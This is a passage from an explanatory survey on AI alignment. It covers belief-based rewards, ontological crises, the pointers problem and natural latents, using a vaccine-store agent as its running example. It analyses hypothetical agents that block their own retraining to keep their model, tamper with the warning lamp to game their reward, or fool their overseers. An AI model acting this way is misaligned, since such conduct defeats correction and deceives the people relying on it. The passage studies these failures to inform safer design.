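Everitt and colleagues analyse a version of Hibbard's design in which a fixed reward function takes the agent's belief as its input, in whatever form the agent's predictive model stores it. One model might store 90% confidence that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2 as (0.9, 0.1), while another stores the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). If developers replaced the first model with the second, the reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour, even though nothing in the environment had changed.

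In the vaccine store example, suppose the reward is 100 times the first number in the model's pair of probabilities. The original model puts the probability of "cold" first, so a belief that the store is 80% likely to be cold earns 80. If a retrained model is just as accurate but puts "warm" first, the same belief earns only 20. An agent that can switch off the compressor without penalty now expects a reward of 100 for doing so, because the store is certain to become warm.

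Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI). The agent might pay for a repair on Monday and undo it on Tuesday. They distinguish two ways an agent can plan when its model may change. A TI-considering agent predicts that its future self will act on whatever model it has by then. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if it will use its present model to choose all its future actions.

Suppose the developers will retrain the program tonight, swapping the two numbers, and the program can block the retraining by giving up 2 points. Tomorrow it can look at the lamp, order a repair or switch off the compressor. The TI-considering agent predicts that, if retrained, it will switch off the compressor, which scores 0 under its present model and reward function. If it blocks the retraining, it can look at the lamp and order a repair if it is red, for an expected 95.8 − 2 = 93.8 points, so it blocks.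 The TI-ignoring agent expects 95.8 points whether or not the retraining happens, so it doesn't block the retraining, and the next day it switches off the compressor.

Claims 8 and 9 of the paper generalize this example. According to Claim 8, a TI-considering agent with belief-based rewards may have an incentive to preserve its predictive model. According to Claim 9, a TI-ignoring agent has no incentive to influence the model, provided that it doesn't treat its future models as evidence about the world. Claim 8 is worded with "may" because the causal diagrams behind both claims can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

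Both claims assume that the reward function stays fixed and that the predictive model is private, meaning that it and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions. The model would not be private if nurses could see the program's probability for "cold" on a screen and threw vaccines away whenever it was low. The program could then save the vaccines by raising the number.

Neither type of agent is safe in every case. The TI-considering agent may resist a retraining that would make its predictions more accurate, while the TI-ignoring agent accepts a botched one. The developers can avoid choosing between them by updating the reward function together with the model, so that it reads the second number instead of the first. The TI-considering agent then has no reason to interfere, since its future self will pursue the same goal.

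Claim 9 does not by itself stop the agent from tampering with its sensors. The reward function must also interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, or the agent can look for beliefs that the function scores wrongly. Suppose the model stores four probabilities, in this order: cold with the lamp intact, warm with the lamp wired, cold with the lamp wired, and warm with the lamp intact. The programmer thinks the first two both mean "cold" and adds them up to calculate the reward. Wiring the lamp and switching off the compressor puts all the probability on the second entry, for a reward of 100. The agent has not altered its model, and it knows that the store is warm. Everitt and colleagues point out that if the agent does not alter its model, the relation between states and stored beliefs stays stable, so a correct interpretation is possible in principle, though someone still has to find it.

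### Ontological crises

When only the code changes, an exact translation exists because both models contain the same states. If the new model divides up the world differently, there may be no exact translation. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its utility function defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects. The agent then can't evaluate any plan until it decides how its old goal applies to the new states. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

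The problem can arise even when the goal is precisely defined. The LessWrong entry *ontology identification* gives the example of an agent that should turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. If the agent's first model treats all carbon atoms as identical and a later one distinguishes them by their number of neutrons, the agent has to decide whether the heavier kinds still count.

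Pärnpuu's philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), argues that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems that need different solutions. In some cases the new model has a different level of detail from the old one, as when physicists moved from atoms to subatomic particles. In others the level of detail stays the same but the context changes. For example, a pointing finger is neutral in one culture and insulting in another. If the clinic switched to vaccines that need deep freezing, its model could keep the same list of temperatures, but "cold" would no longer pick out the right ones. Pärnpuu noted that developers at the time could still avoid the problem by supervising changes to a system's model. He expected this to fail once systems revised their models in ways that nobody had predicted during development.

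An agent whose utility function is defined over its observations avoids the crisis, because its observations keep the same form whatever it believes about their causes. De Blanc rejects this option because, as with reward channels, the agent may manipulate the signal instead of achieving what its builders wanted.

### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc uses finite state models, which relate hidden states, actions and observations as the POMDPs described earlier do. The old model $O_0$ and the new model $O_1$ may have different numbers of states, $n_0$ and $n_1$, but they share actions and observations, which depend on the agent's body. A transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$ gives the probability of each next state, and an output matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation. Each column of a matrix is the distribution for one starting state.

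The utility function $U$ assigns numbers to states of $O_0$. To extend it, de Blanc looks for an interpretation map $\phi$, which translates each new state into a probability distribution over old ones. It is a matrix with $n_0$ rows and $n_1$ columns. The utility of a new state $j$ is then the average utility of the old states that it translates into:

$$(U \circ \phi)(j) = \sum_{i} \phi_{ij}\, U(i).$$

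He wants $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on their states' labels. If the models have the same structure, $\phi$ should map one exactly onto the other, and if their structures are nearly the same, $\phi$ should come close to doing so. For the two models in the retraining example, $\phi$ would swap the two states back.

To find $\phi$, he also looks for a map from old states to new ones, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. The agent should be able to use either model to simulate the other. To predict what an action will do in the new model, for instance, it could translate the present state into the old model, apply the old transition rule and translate the result back. De Blanc therefore chooses the two maps that minimize

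$$\begin{aligned}
&\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi\big) \\
+ &\sum_x \mathrm{KL}\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \phi^{-1}\big).
\end{aligned}$$

Here KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between matching columns, summed over the columns. The first line measures how badly the old model reproduces the new one's transitions and observations, and the second measures the reverse. The formula in de Blanc's paper multiplies the output matrices on both sides, which their dimensions don't allow, so the output terms above follow his verbal description instead.

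### The corridor

De Blanc tests the method on an agent whose old model is a corridor with four places. The agent can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to walk past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. In the old model's transition matrix for moving right, the column for the first place has a 1 in the second row and zeros elsewhere. The column for the fourth place has its 1 in the fourth row, because the agent can't go any further. In the output matrix, the columns for the second and third places are identical, because the agent sees the same thing in both.

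The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places. Intuitively, it should still go to the right end. De Blanc grants that one could make a weak case for the fourth place, since the old right end was three steps from the left. He used a hill-climbing program, which starts from random maps and keeps making small improvements. The program found several solutions that no small change could improve. The table below gives the $\phi$ from the best of ten runs, with one row for each column of the matrix.

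The ends of the new corridor translate into the ends of the old one. The middle place translates into the old second and third places, each with a probability of about one half, because the old corridor had no middle place and looks the same from either end. The last two columns of the table show the resulting utilities for de Blanc's goal and for an invented goal that gave the four old places utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

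| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 | Utility for reaching the right end | Utility for the graded goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

For de Blanc's goal, the translation agrees with intuition. The graded goal becomes uneven, since steps near the ends change utility by 1 and steps near the middle change it by 0.5. Suppose each step also lowers utility by 0.7. An agent starting in the second place from the left would walk to the right end of the old corridor. In the new corridor it would stay where it is, because the three steps would subtract 2.1 and add only 2. It would walk if the utilities were evenly spaced at 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3. A designer who wants utilities to rise evenly has to add that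 preference, because the divergence compares only predictions.

The maps also lose information. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. Each of the four old places does return to itself with a probability of at least 0.85, but the middle of the new corridor does so with a probability of only 0.28, because the agent can't keep five places distinct when it describes them using four. Predictions also become less accurate. If the agent uses the old model to predict where a step right from the second place leads, it assigns a probability of 0.28 to the third place, which is correct, and 0.72 to the fourth.

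De Blanc presents the method as a starting point for discussion. He calls it ad hoc and notes that it covers only finite state models and is computationally intractable for large ones. For two models with 30 yes-or-no variables each, $\phi$ would have more than $10^{18}$ entries. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths and agents whose sensors or motors change. He would also like to remove the distinction between uncertainty about which model is right and uncertainty about the state within a model. A designer could then give utilities for some states of a single large model and have the agent generalize to the rest.

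### Good matches that miss the point

Because $\phi$ depends only on how states behave, it can't distinguish states that behave alike. Suppose the clinic has no chemical test for counterfeit vials and no way to replace them. If the old and new models both contain "genuine" and "counterfeit", a map that swaps them has the same divergence as one that keeps them in place. The agent might then come to value counterfeits without its predictions getting any worse.

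A map can also miss a distinction that the old model never made. Suppose the program learns that "cold" covers two conditions, chilled and frozen, and that freezing ruins the vaccines in this clinic. The lamp is equally likely to be green in both conditions, and neither resembles "warm", so $\phi$ translates both into "cold" and the program values both at 100. If a repair leaves the store frozen 30% of the time, the program values a repair at 90, while the clinic would value it at 60. The designers chose the word "cold" because they wanted usable vaccines, but the old model doesn't include that reason. This error is harder to notice than swapping "cold" and "warm", which would alarm the staff immediately, because a program that values frozen and chilled stores equally looks normal until patients fall ill.

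Kosoy has a different doubt about the method. She sees no reason why de Blanc's composed utility should meet the averaging condition she places on her instrumental rewards, and nothing in his divergence enforces it. Her rewards need no translation, because the observable consequences of a state are the same in every ontology. As one alternative, she suggests looking for the instrumental reward function with the shortest program among those that agree with the original one on the original states.

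### A coarse ontology from the start

De Blanc imagined that in practice the programmer would give the agent many possible ontologies and translate the utility function into all of them before switching it on. Kosoy has since sketched a design in which each hypothesis comes with its own translation. The designer first writes a coarse ontological model, whose states are the ones that matter to the objective, and defines a reward $r$ on them. Every hypothesis $M_k$ that the agent considers must then include an interpretation map $\iota_k$ from its own, more detailed states into the coarse ones. The agent's utility estimate is

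$$\sum_k P(M_k \mid h) \sum_s P(s \mid h, M_k)\; r(\iota_k(s)).$$

Suppose one hypothesis about the vaccine store tracks wear on the compressor and another tracks the temperature to a tenth of a degree. Each includes a map that labels its states "cold" or "warm". The agent gives the first hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.4. If the store is cold with probability 0.9 under the first and 0.7 under the second, the agent's overall probability that it is cold is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.82. As evidence shifts probability from one hypothesis to the other, the agent never has to work out what "cold" means.

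The maps must make the starting states correspond, and when the agent translates a hypothesis's predictions into coarse terms, the coarse model must allow the result. Kosoy's coarse model therefore specifies a set of permitted distributions, where an ordinary POMDP would specify just one. Suppose the corridor's coarse states are "left end", "middle" and "right end". An ordinary POMDP would have to give a single probability, such as one half, for reaching the right end by moving right from the middle. The four-place corridor wouldn't fit, since the true probability is 0 from the second place and 1 from the third. If Kosoy's model allows any probability from 0 to 1 for this move, corridors with three, four, five or fifty places all fit exactly, and the right end keeps its utility in each.

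Sets of distributions come from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning that Kosoy helped develop. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), she says it is meant for cases where none of the agent's hypotheses is true, because the real world is much more complex than any model could capture.

The designer still has to decide how much the coarse model should rule out. Suppose two hypotheses agree about everything in the clinic, but one maps "temperature below 8 °C" to "cold" and the other maps "lamp circuit set to green" to "cold". No observation can favour either, since they make the same predictions. The coarse model can exclude the second with a rule that wiring the lamp never changes whether the store is cold. But each added rule may also exclude the truth. For instance, if the coarse corridor always leads from the left end to the middle, the agent can never learn that it is in a corridor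 with only two places. Kosoy acknowledges that she has not settled what such an agent can be guaranteed to learn when observations cannot distinguish between hypotheses.

### Confusion instead of crisis

An agent whose prior and utility function use one fixed ontology never faces de Blanc's crisis, because it can't leave that ontology. If the world doesn't fit, the agent may just become more confused. Suppose an agent can consider only the four-place corridor, but assumes each step has a 10% chance of failing. In the real corridor, which has five places and where steps never fail, walking from end to end always takes four steps. The agent expects three steps with probability 0.73 and four with probability 0.22. Under its model, the probability that ten crossings would all take four steps is about one in four million. But it has no other hypothesis, so it concludes that exactly one step failed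 on each crossing.

This agent still reaches the right end, which it can recognize by sight. A more flexible agent, designed to heat a room, could end up further from its designers' intentions. If its prior covers every arrangement of classical atoms, it might explain quantum experiments by supposing that the atoms form an enormous computer, which simulates a quantum world and feeds the agent the results. Its utility function would still apply unchanged, but the temperature it refers to would be that of the imagined computer instead of the room.

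Kosoy's coarse ontology is also permanent, so her design is open to this objection whenever the coarse model is too narrow. The defence is that the designer can fix only the few rules that give the objective its meaning and leave the rest open.

### Values about things that do not exist

Sometimes the new model has nothing that corresponds to the old variable. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth asks how the inputs to a person's values can be both the actual state of the world and high-level objects that may not exist. For example, someone might want ghosts to be happy.

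If the old model allowed for the absence of ghosts, the person can value that any ghosts there are should be happy without trouble. As the person's probability for ghosts falls, this value affects fewer and fewer decisions. Pärnpuu's example is an agent with the goal of finding someone's sister when there is no sister. Suppose finding her adds 100 to the agent's utility, searching subtracts 5, and a search is certain to succeed if she exists. The agent can then work out, without a new theory of value, that it should search as long as it gives her existence a probability above 0.05 and otherwise stop.

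A crisis occurs when the new model lacks something that the old model took for granted and that much of the utility function depended on. Suppose a villager wants above all to please the spirits of her ancestors. In her model, the spirits are either content or angry, watering the fields makes them content, and content spirits send good harvests. She then learns that there are no spirits and that harvests depend on whether the soil is moist. De Blanc's $\phi$ must map each new state to a distribution over old ones, since each column adds up to 1. The best match for moist soil is contented spirits, so under the composed utility function she should keep watering. She might accept this, or she might object that she never cared about soil.

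A designer could instead allow the translation to return "no match." The agent then needs a utility for unmatched states, and zero is not a neutral choice, because the zero point of a utility function is arbitrary. Suppose content spirits are worth 100 and angry ones 0. Assigning 0 to a world without spirits makes it as bad as one where they are angry. Subtracting 100 from both values leaves the preferences unchanged, but a world without spirits, still assigned 0, is now as good as one where they are content.

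Kosoy's design can run into the same difficulty. An agent that starts in the middle of the corridor and wants to reach the right end might discover that the corridor is a loop. The loop hypothesis fits the coarse model, with every place mapped to "middle". Every state then has a utility of 0, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action over another.

### Rescuing the utility function

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of indifference in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* (2016). He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, in the world and not just as a sensation, and who then learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that heat is this motion and go on valuing it, rather than despair that the universe contains no real heat. His general rule is that if something valuable turns out to consist of certain parts, then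 by default those parts, suitably arranged, take its place in the utility function.

Yudkowsky presents this as a claim about what people ought to do, which physics alone doesn't settle. A person who has erased every feeling about warmth and a person who values disordered motion are both consistent, so someone who is still confused can't choose between these outcomes by asking which is coherent. Yudkowsky appeals instead to the intuition that it makes little sense to become an agent whose utility is zero everywhere. He also suggests asking what someone would value if they had grown up knowing the truth and nobody had suggested that it was upsetting. He accepts that it is circular to say people "should" rescue their values, because the idea of "should" may itself need rescuing, but he considers the loop self-consistent.

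Some rescues take more than a simple substitution. If people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing, they would later learn that the two have different physical causes. They could still value both, or the discovery might change how they feel about one of them. The same options exist for the program whose "cold" category turns out to contain both frozen and chilled stores.

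A harder case arises when people base their values on a false theory. Suppose they had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that this fluid was what made warmth good. They could look for the closest thing to caloric in the new physics, which Yudkowsky suggests might be electricity. De Blanc's method would probably make the better choice of particle motion, because it matches states by what they predict, and particle motion is what melts ice. Yudkowsky prefers to go back to the feelings about warmth that came before the theory and apply those to the new physics. Similarly, someone who believed that goodness was whatever God commands, and then lost her faith, could search for a substitute for God or return to the moral feelings that the theory was meant to explain. In Pärnpuu's version, a devout Christian stops believing but still wants to help the poor, and comes to justify it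 by the common good.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know how far back to go. In another of his examples, Alice believes in private property and is troubled to learn that property consists of atoms, some of which she exchanges with the air at every breath. Her belief didn't rest on a mistake about atoms, so she can reasonably keep the whole theory and fit it to the new physics. Discarding all explicit theories could also lose some of the best ones. Christian theology seems to have helped people conclude that slavery was wrong, and people who no longer accept the theology still want to keep that conclusion.

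Going back in this way takes more information than de Blanc's method uses. His agent has an old model, a new model and a list of utilities, but no record of why each state was given its utility. To identify frozen vaccines as worthless, the maintenance program would need a record that "cold" was given its value because cold vaccines work. The designers could write this reason into the objective by assigning the 100 points to vaccines that protect patients. The program would then need variables for vaccines and immunity, and a later discovery about immunity could raise the same problem.

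## Aiming at variables in another agent's world model

De Blanc's agent has to carry a utility function from its old world model into its new one. A similar problem arises when one agent works for another. Suppose the clinic's manager wants her vaccines cold, and a machine with a far more detailed model of refrigeration acts on her behalf. "Cold" is a variable in her model, and the machine has to work out what corresponds to it in its own. It can observe what she does and says, but it can't read her model directly.

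### The pointers problem

Wentworth named this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He treats a person as an expected utility maximizer whose utility depends mostly on latent variables. To the person, these variables feel like pointers to real things. The problem is to identify which functions of which variables, if any, in the environment or in another agent's model correspond to the person's latent variables. Solving it also requires a definition of "correspond" precise enough to build into a machine's objective.

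A machine could avoid the question by optimizing the person's estimate of her utility. Wentworth imagines an AI system that shows someone pictures from possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. She ranks a world low if she sees mass graves, but she can't mark it down for a genocide that the pictures don't show. Most pictures of mass graves would come from news broadcasts, so the system may learn that she wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

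Asking her to rank the system's possible actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because she can't work out all their consequences and her model may predict some of them wrongly. An action may also involve things her model doesn't include, just as a premodern person's model wouldn't include genetic engineering.

Alternatively, the machine could adopt the person's model, along with its mistakes. If the manager believes that any humming compressor is a working one, the machine would leave broken compressors alone as long as they hummed. If the machine keeps its own model, it will predict better, but it may have no variable for what the manager values. Wentworth considered this the main conceptual barrier to AI alignment when he wrote the essay in 2020.

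He doesn't think the problem is always insoluble. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an observer can learn something about other trees by examining one. Even an alien with a very different world model could notice this pattern, because it helps with prediction.

### Variables that do not carry over

Sometimes the machine's model has no counterpart for the person's variable. Demski's follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of depression, which people talk about as a single hidden condition that produces various symptoms. Many psychologists instead believe it is a set of problems that reinforce one another. A machine that models each of these links separately may have no variable for depression. It might then aim only to convince people that depression has been cured. It could also use the simpler human model, but it would then lose the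 detailed knowledge that made it useful.

In other cases the person never computes the variable. If the manager is responsible for 500 stores, she may have no estimate for most of them, so the machine has no estimate to copy for those stores. Her behaviour may not reveal what she values either. If one manager cares about a store in another country and a second manager doesn't, but neither can affect it, they will make the same choices. A machine that could repair that store would need to know whether its manager cares about it.

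The available data may also not determine the variable, as when counterfeit vials look genuine. The manager's choices depend on her estimate of whether the vials are genuine, not on the truth. If she refuses to give up 5 points for certified vials, she may be at least 95% confident in her supplier, or she may not care about counterfeits. The machine has to distinguish these explanations before it can tell what she wants, and even then it will not know whether the vials are genuine.

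### Related problems

Demski separates several problems that people discuss under the same name. Goodhart's law makes them all matter more. It is the observation that a measure which normally tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it when someone optimizes the measure. A machine with an approximate version of the manager's values could search for the situations where the approximation is worst.

One of these problems is to define what a person's values would imply if she could think through far more than she can. Demski calls this the problem of amplified values. Proposed answers include the judgement she would reach with the help of many assistants, or after watching AI systems debate the options. A separate problem is to give a machine a short instruction to learn human values, since nobody can write the values out. The machine would then share the person's aims before it knew much about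 those aims.

Learning values from behaviour is difficult even if the machine and the person share an ontology. Demski cites a result by Stuart Armstrong showing that many combinations of values and irrationality fit the same behaviour, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve this. A learner could infer a utility function with the wrong sign. Armstrong concludes that the machine needs further assumptions about people, like those people seem to use to understand one another.

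Finally, Hibbard raised the danger that a machine will change a person's values to make them easier to satisfy. One remedy is for the machine to serve her values as they are at each moment, but its aims would then shift whenever hers did. If it instead served the values she had when she switched it on, its aims would be stable, but it might resist her after she changed her mind.

Another proposal, which Demski tentatively attributes to Armstrong, is for the machine to plan as if its actions could not manipulate Sally. This can produce plans that make no sense. Suppose Sally and Ben are in the same room and equally easy to persuade. The machine would plan for a remark to persuade Ben but leave Sally unmoved, when both would actually react the same way.

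### Whose beliefs the machine should use

Suppose the lamp is green, so the manager gives a probability of 0.974 that the store is cold. The machine has listened to the compressor and gives only 0.3. A repair takes away 10 points. By the machine's beliefs, a repair is worth 90 and leaving the store alone is worth 30. By the manager's beliefs, leaving it alone is worth 97.4.

Demski argues that the machine should use the manager's prior as well as her utility function. The more obvious design would use the machine's beliefs instead of her prior, because the machine knows more, but he objects that she might have no reason to trust the result. If the machine believed the moon was made of blue cheese, it could make plans on that basis that she would reject, even though it had copied her utility function perfectly.

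This need not waste what the machine knows, because the manager's prior includes her opinion of the machine. Suppose she thinks that it gives a warning for 90% of warm stores and 5% of cold ones, whatever the lamp shows. By her own standards, a warning should lower the probability of cold from 0.974 to

$$\frac{0.974 \times 0.05}{0.974 \times 0.05 + 0.026 \times 0.90} \approx 0.68,$$

so the machine should order a repair. If she thinks that warnings are just as common for cold stores as for warm ones, her probability should stay at 0.974, and the machine should leave the store alone.

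Many people dislike this proposal because human beliefs are often badly wrong. Demski replies that he means the prior a person would endorse after reflection, not the one that best explains their behaviour, mistakes included. People often discover that something they valued does not exist in the way they had imagined, and the machine should learn which responses to such discoveries they approve of.

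In his follow-up essay, he suggests that a machine should use models that, according to human beliefs, track what people care about. The manager has to believe that the machine's estimate is correlated with the true state of the store, not just with her own estimate, because the machine could achieve the second correlation by fooling her. She can also believe that the machine tracks the variable better than she does. Demski compares her to a patient whose psychiatrist has won a Nobel Prize for a new theory of depression. The patient might trust the psychiatrist's judgement of how depressed he is more than his own, without understanding the theory.

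Wentworth agrees that the best solution needs reflection of this kind, but he expects that a general method exists for finding correspondences between models. The method would have to report an error when a variable had no counterpart, instead of returning a bad match. He thinks such errors would be fairly rare in practice. Someone would still have to decide what the machine should do when one occurred.

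Demski doubts that translation is the right goal. He would like a machine's objective to handle the lack of a good translation without a special rule, and he sees no strong reason why a person should want the best available translation of her values. The earlier case of the frozen store supports his doubt. Translating "frozen" as "cold" raises no error, but the manager would object once she learned what freezing does. Demski's approach could handle this case, but the machine would have to predict which objections she would endorse on reflection, and nobody has a precise account of how it would do so.

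Kosoy agrees with Demski that the machine should use the person's prior, but asks how a machine with the same prior and utility function could do any better than the person does. To infer her prior from her behaviour, the machine has to assume that she already acts almost optimally according to it.

Her answer is that the machine has different ways of observing and acting. For example, it could hear vibrations in the compressor that the manager can't. To cover a machine that is simply more intelligent, Kosoy suggests treating the ability to run programs as another piece of equipment. An agent with a programmable computer can, in effect, consider a richer set of hypotheses than one without.

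### Finding a variable and caring about it

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has questioned how much of this should be treated as one problem. He expects an advanced AI system to understand what people mean by ordinary sentences, so the manager could identify the right variable in the system's model by describing what she wants. Making the system care about that variable would be a separate problem of motivation.

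Ngo illustrates the distinction with an alien who has a long conversation with a human about happiness. By the end, they agree on exactly what the word refers to, but the alien still doesn't care whether humans are happy. Ngo thinks this is very different from the problem of helping a child who believes in ghosts, because the child's concept refers to nothing.

Wentworth replies that even if the right variable exists somewhere in the system, the designers can't use it in training until they know which variable it is or have some other way to refer to it. Suppose they train a system to maximize how often someone presses a button, and that person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The system may understand the request perfectly and still supply a design with harmful side effects that nobody will notice until after the person has pressed the button.

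Wentworth sees the pointers problem as specifying what someone means well enough that a system following the specification would do what they meant. Getting the system to follow the specification is another problem. The two are hard to separate in practice because designers often specify what they want through the same feedback that shapes the system's motives.

### Natural latents

A world model that experimenters recover from behaviour has to be expressed in somebody's latent variables, so Levine asks whether two agents' latent variables must translate into each other if their models make the same predictions. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a partial answer. Wentworth and Lorell were encouraged by how quickly babies learn words. A baby needs only a few examples, so it must have largely identified the possible meanings before it hears the word.

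They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who give the same probabilities to two sets of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2).$$

The left condition, mediation, means that once Alice knows $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ gives her no more information about $X_2$. The right condition, redundancy, means that she could work out $\Lambda$ from either set of observations alone.

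The temperature of a gas in equilibrium approximately meets both conditions. Someone could estimate it accurately from any reasonably large region of the gas. Given the temperature, the detailed motion of particles in one region gives almost no information about the motion in a distant region.

If Alice's variable $\Lambda$ is natural, it must be a function of any latent variable $\Lambda^B$ that Bob uses, as long as $\Lambda^B$ satisfies mediation. By mediation, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $\Lambda^B$, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are too. Both equal $\Lambda$, so they always equal each other. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of $\Lambda^B$ allows only one value of $\Lambda$.

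Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that Alice's variable must be natural if it satisfies mediation and is guaranteed to be a function of whichever variable Bob chooses. Bob could choose $X_1$ as his latent variable, since it accounts for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common, so Alice's variable must be a function of $X_1$. He could also choose $X_2$, so her variable must be a function of $X_2$ too, and it therefore satisfies redundancy. If both agents use natural latents, each variable is a function of the other.

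### What approximation costs

Few interesting variables meet the conditions exactly. For approximate cases, Wentworth and Lorell measure errors in bits of entropy, where entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. Let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $\Lambda$ that remains after seeing one set of observations, and let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the error in Bob's mediation condition. The uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains once Bob's is known satisfies

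$$H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda^B) \;\le\; \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

In the vaccine store, let $\Lambda$ be "cold" or "warm", and suppose the store's condition stays constant while Alice takes two batches of lamp readings. The readings are independent given the condition, so mediation is exact. We assume it is also exact for Bob's variable. Before any readings, the uncertainty about the condition is 0.72 bits.

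| Readings in each batch | Uncertainty after one batch | Bound on uncertainty given Bob's variable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 bits | 0.57 bits |
| 5 | 0.014 bits | 0.029 bits |

The bound guarantees very little with one reading per batch, but with five, Bob's variable almost determines whether the store is cold. Bob might not have a variable called "cold". His model might instead distinguish between a compressor that is running, one that has leaked and one that has lost power. The translation would then be that the store is cold if the compressor is running. For a variable with two values, the chance that the best guess is wrong is at most half the remaining entropy in bits, so this translation would be wrong less than 1.5% of the time.

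Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails was more common, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The two results usually agree, except when the coin is nearly fair. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first result. The general bound then implies that the bias determines the first result to within about 0.12 bits. Carol can read that result exactly from the first batch, so a more careful calculation halves the bound.

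Grouping observations into large sets also helps. Any 999 rolls of a biased die give nearly the same estimate of the bias as all 1,000, but the error bound gets worse as the number of separate observations grows. Treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another gives a much tighter bound.

These guarantees cover the easier cases of the pointers problem, but not variables that leave no trace in the observations, such as whether the vials are genuine. The theorem also doesn't identify which of Bob's variables Alice should use. Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to communicate still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents.

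The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is more demanding than it looks, even though it covers only the two chosen sets of observations and lets the manager and her machine disagree about much else. A machine that plans to wire the lamp is considering a situation in which the readings no longer depend on the store. Its translation of "cold" may be almost perfect for ordinary readings but useless for predicting what the manager would want in that situation. A small average error therefore doesn't protect against Goodhart's law, because a machine that searches for high scores won't encounter situations at their ordinary rates.

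### Condensation

A natural latent is a single variable shared by several observations. Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers whole systems of variables, some more general than others. Demski's review, *Condensation* (2025), explains the theory using the example of reference notebooks at an information desk.

Each visitor has one or more questions. Each notebook has a label listing the questions it helps to answer, and a clerk must fetch every notebook whose label includes any of the visitor's questions. The number of pages stored doesn't matter, but the clerk wants to carry as few as possible. Suppose two vaccines share three pages of refrigeration instructions, and each also needs one page of its own.

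| Arrangement | Pages for one question | Pages for both questions |
|---|---|---|
| A separate notebook for each vaccine | 4 | 8 |
| One notebook for everything | 5 | 5 |
| A shared notebook and one page for each vaccine | 4 | 5 |

The last arrangement is best whichever questions a visitor asks. Ordinary data compression minimises only the length of the complete record, so it gives no reason to prefer this arrangement to a single five-page notebook. Condensation favours keeping the general principles of refrigeration separate from the facts about each vaccine.

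In the probabilistic version, latent variables replace the notebooks and entropy replaces the number of pages. For each set of questions, we add up the entropies of the variables needed to answer them, conditioning the more specific variables on the more general ones. This total can't be lower than the entropy of the answers themselves. A system of variables that reaches this minimum for every set of questions is a perfect condensation. Eisenstat proved that if two systems are both close to perfect for the same questions, their variables must approximately correspond.

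Demski notes that perfect condensation isn't always possible, even approximately, and that the theory accounts for the effort of fetching information but not the effort of computing with it. The results also rely on the rules for questions and labels, which he finds artificial as a model of thought. He thinks researchers need to work through many more examples to see whether the best variables are the ones people find meaningful.

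*Research directions in condensation* (Eisenstat, 2026) describes a stronger condition called almost perfect condensation. It requires that no observation depends on too many latent variables, that each shared variable can be recovered from any large enough group of the observations it affects, and that the variables are approximately independent in a suitable sense. If two systems meet this condition, and within each system no two variables affect nearly the same observations, the variables of the two systems should match one to one.

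One of Eisenstat's examples is a collection of dice with unknown biases, where each observation is the sum of two rolls from different dice. If each die contributes to enough observations, an observer can recover its bias even after losing some of those observations. Eisenstat calls this somewhat artificial and would like better examples.

Many real scenes lack the necessary separation. The position of a tree affects a large part of an image and the shape of a branch affects a smaller part, but the branch is also evidence about the tree. The boundary between "tree" and "branch" might differ between two good models. In such cases, Eisenstat hopes for a weaker result, where a few variables in one model together determine each variable in the other. The manager's "cold" might then correspond to a combination of the machine's variables rather than a single variable that the designers could point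 to.

### Why ratings teach the wrong target

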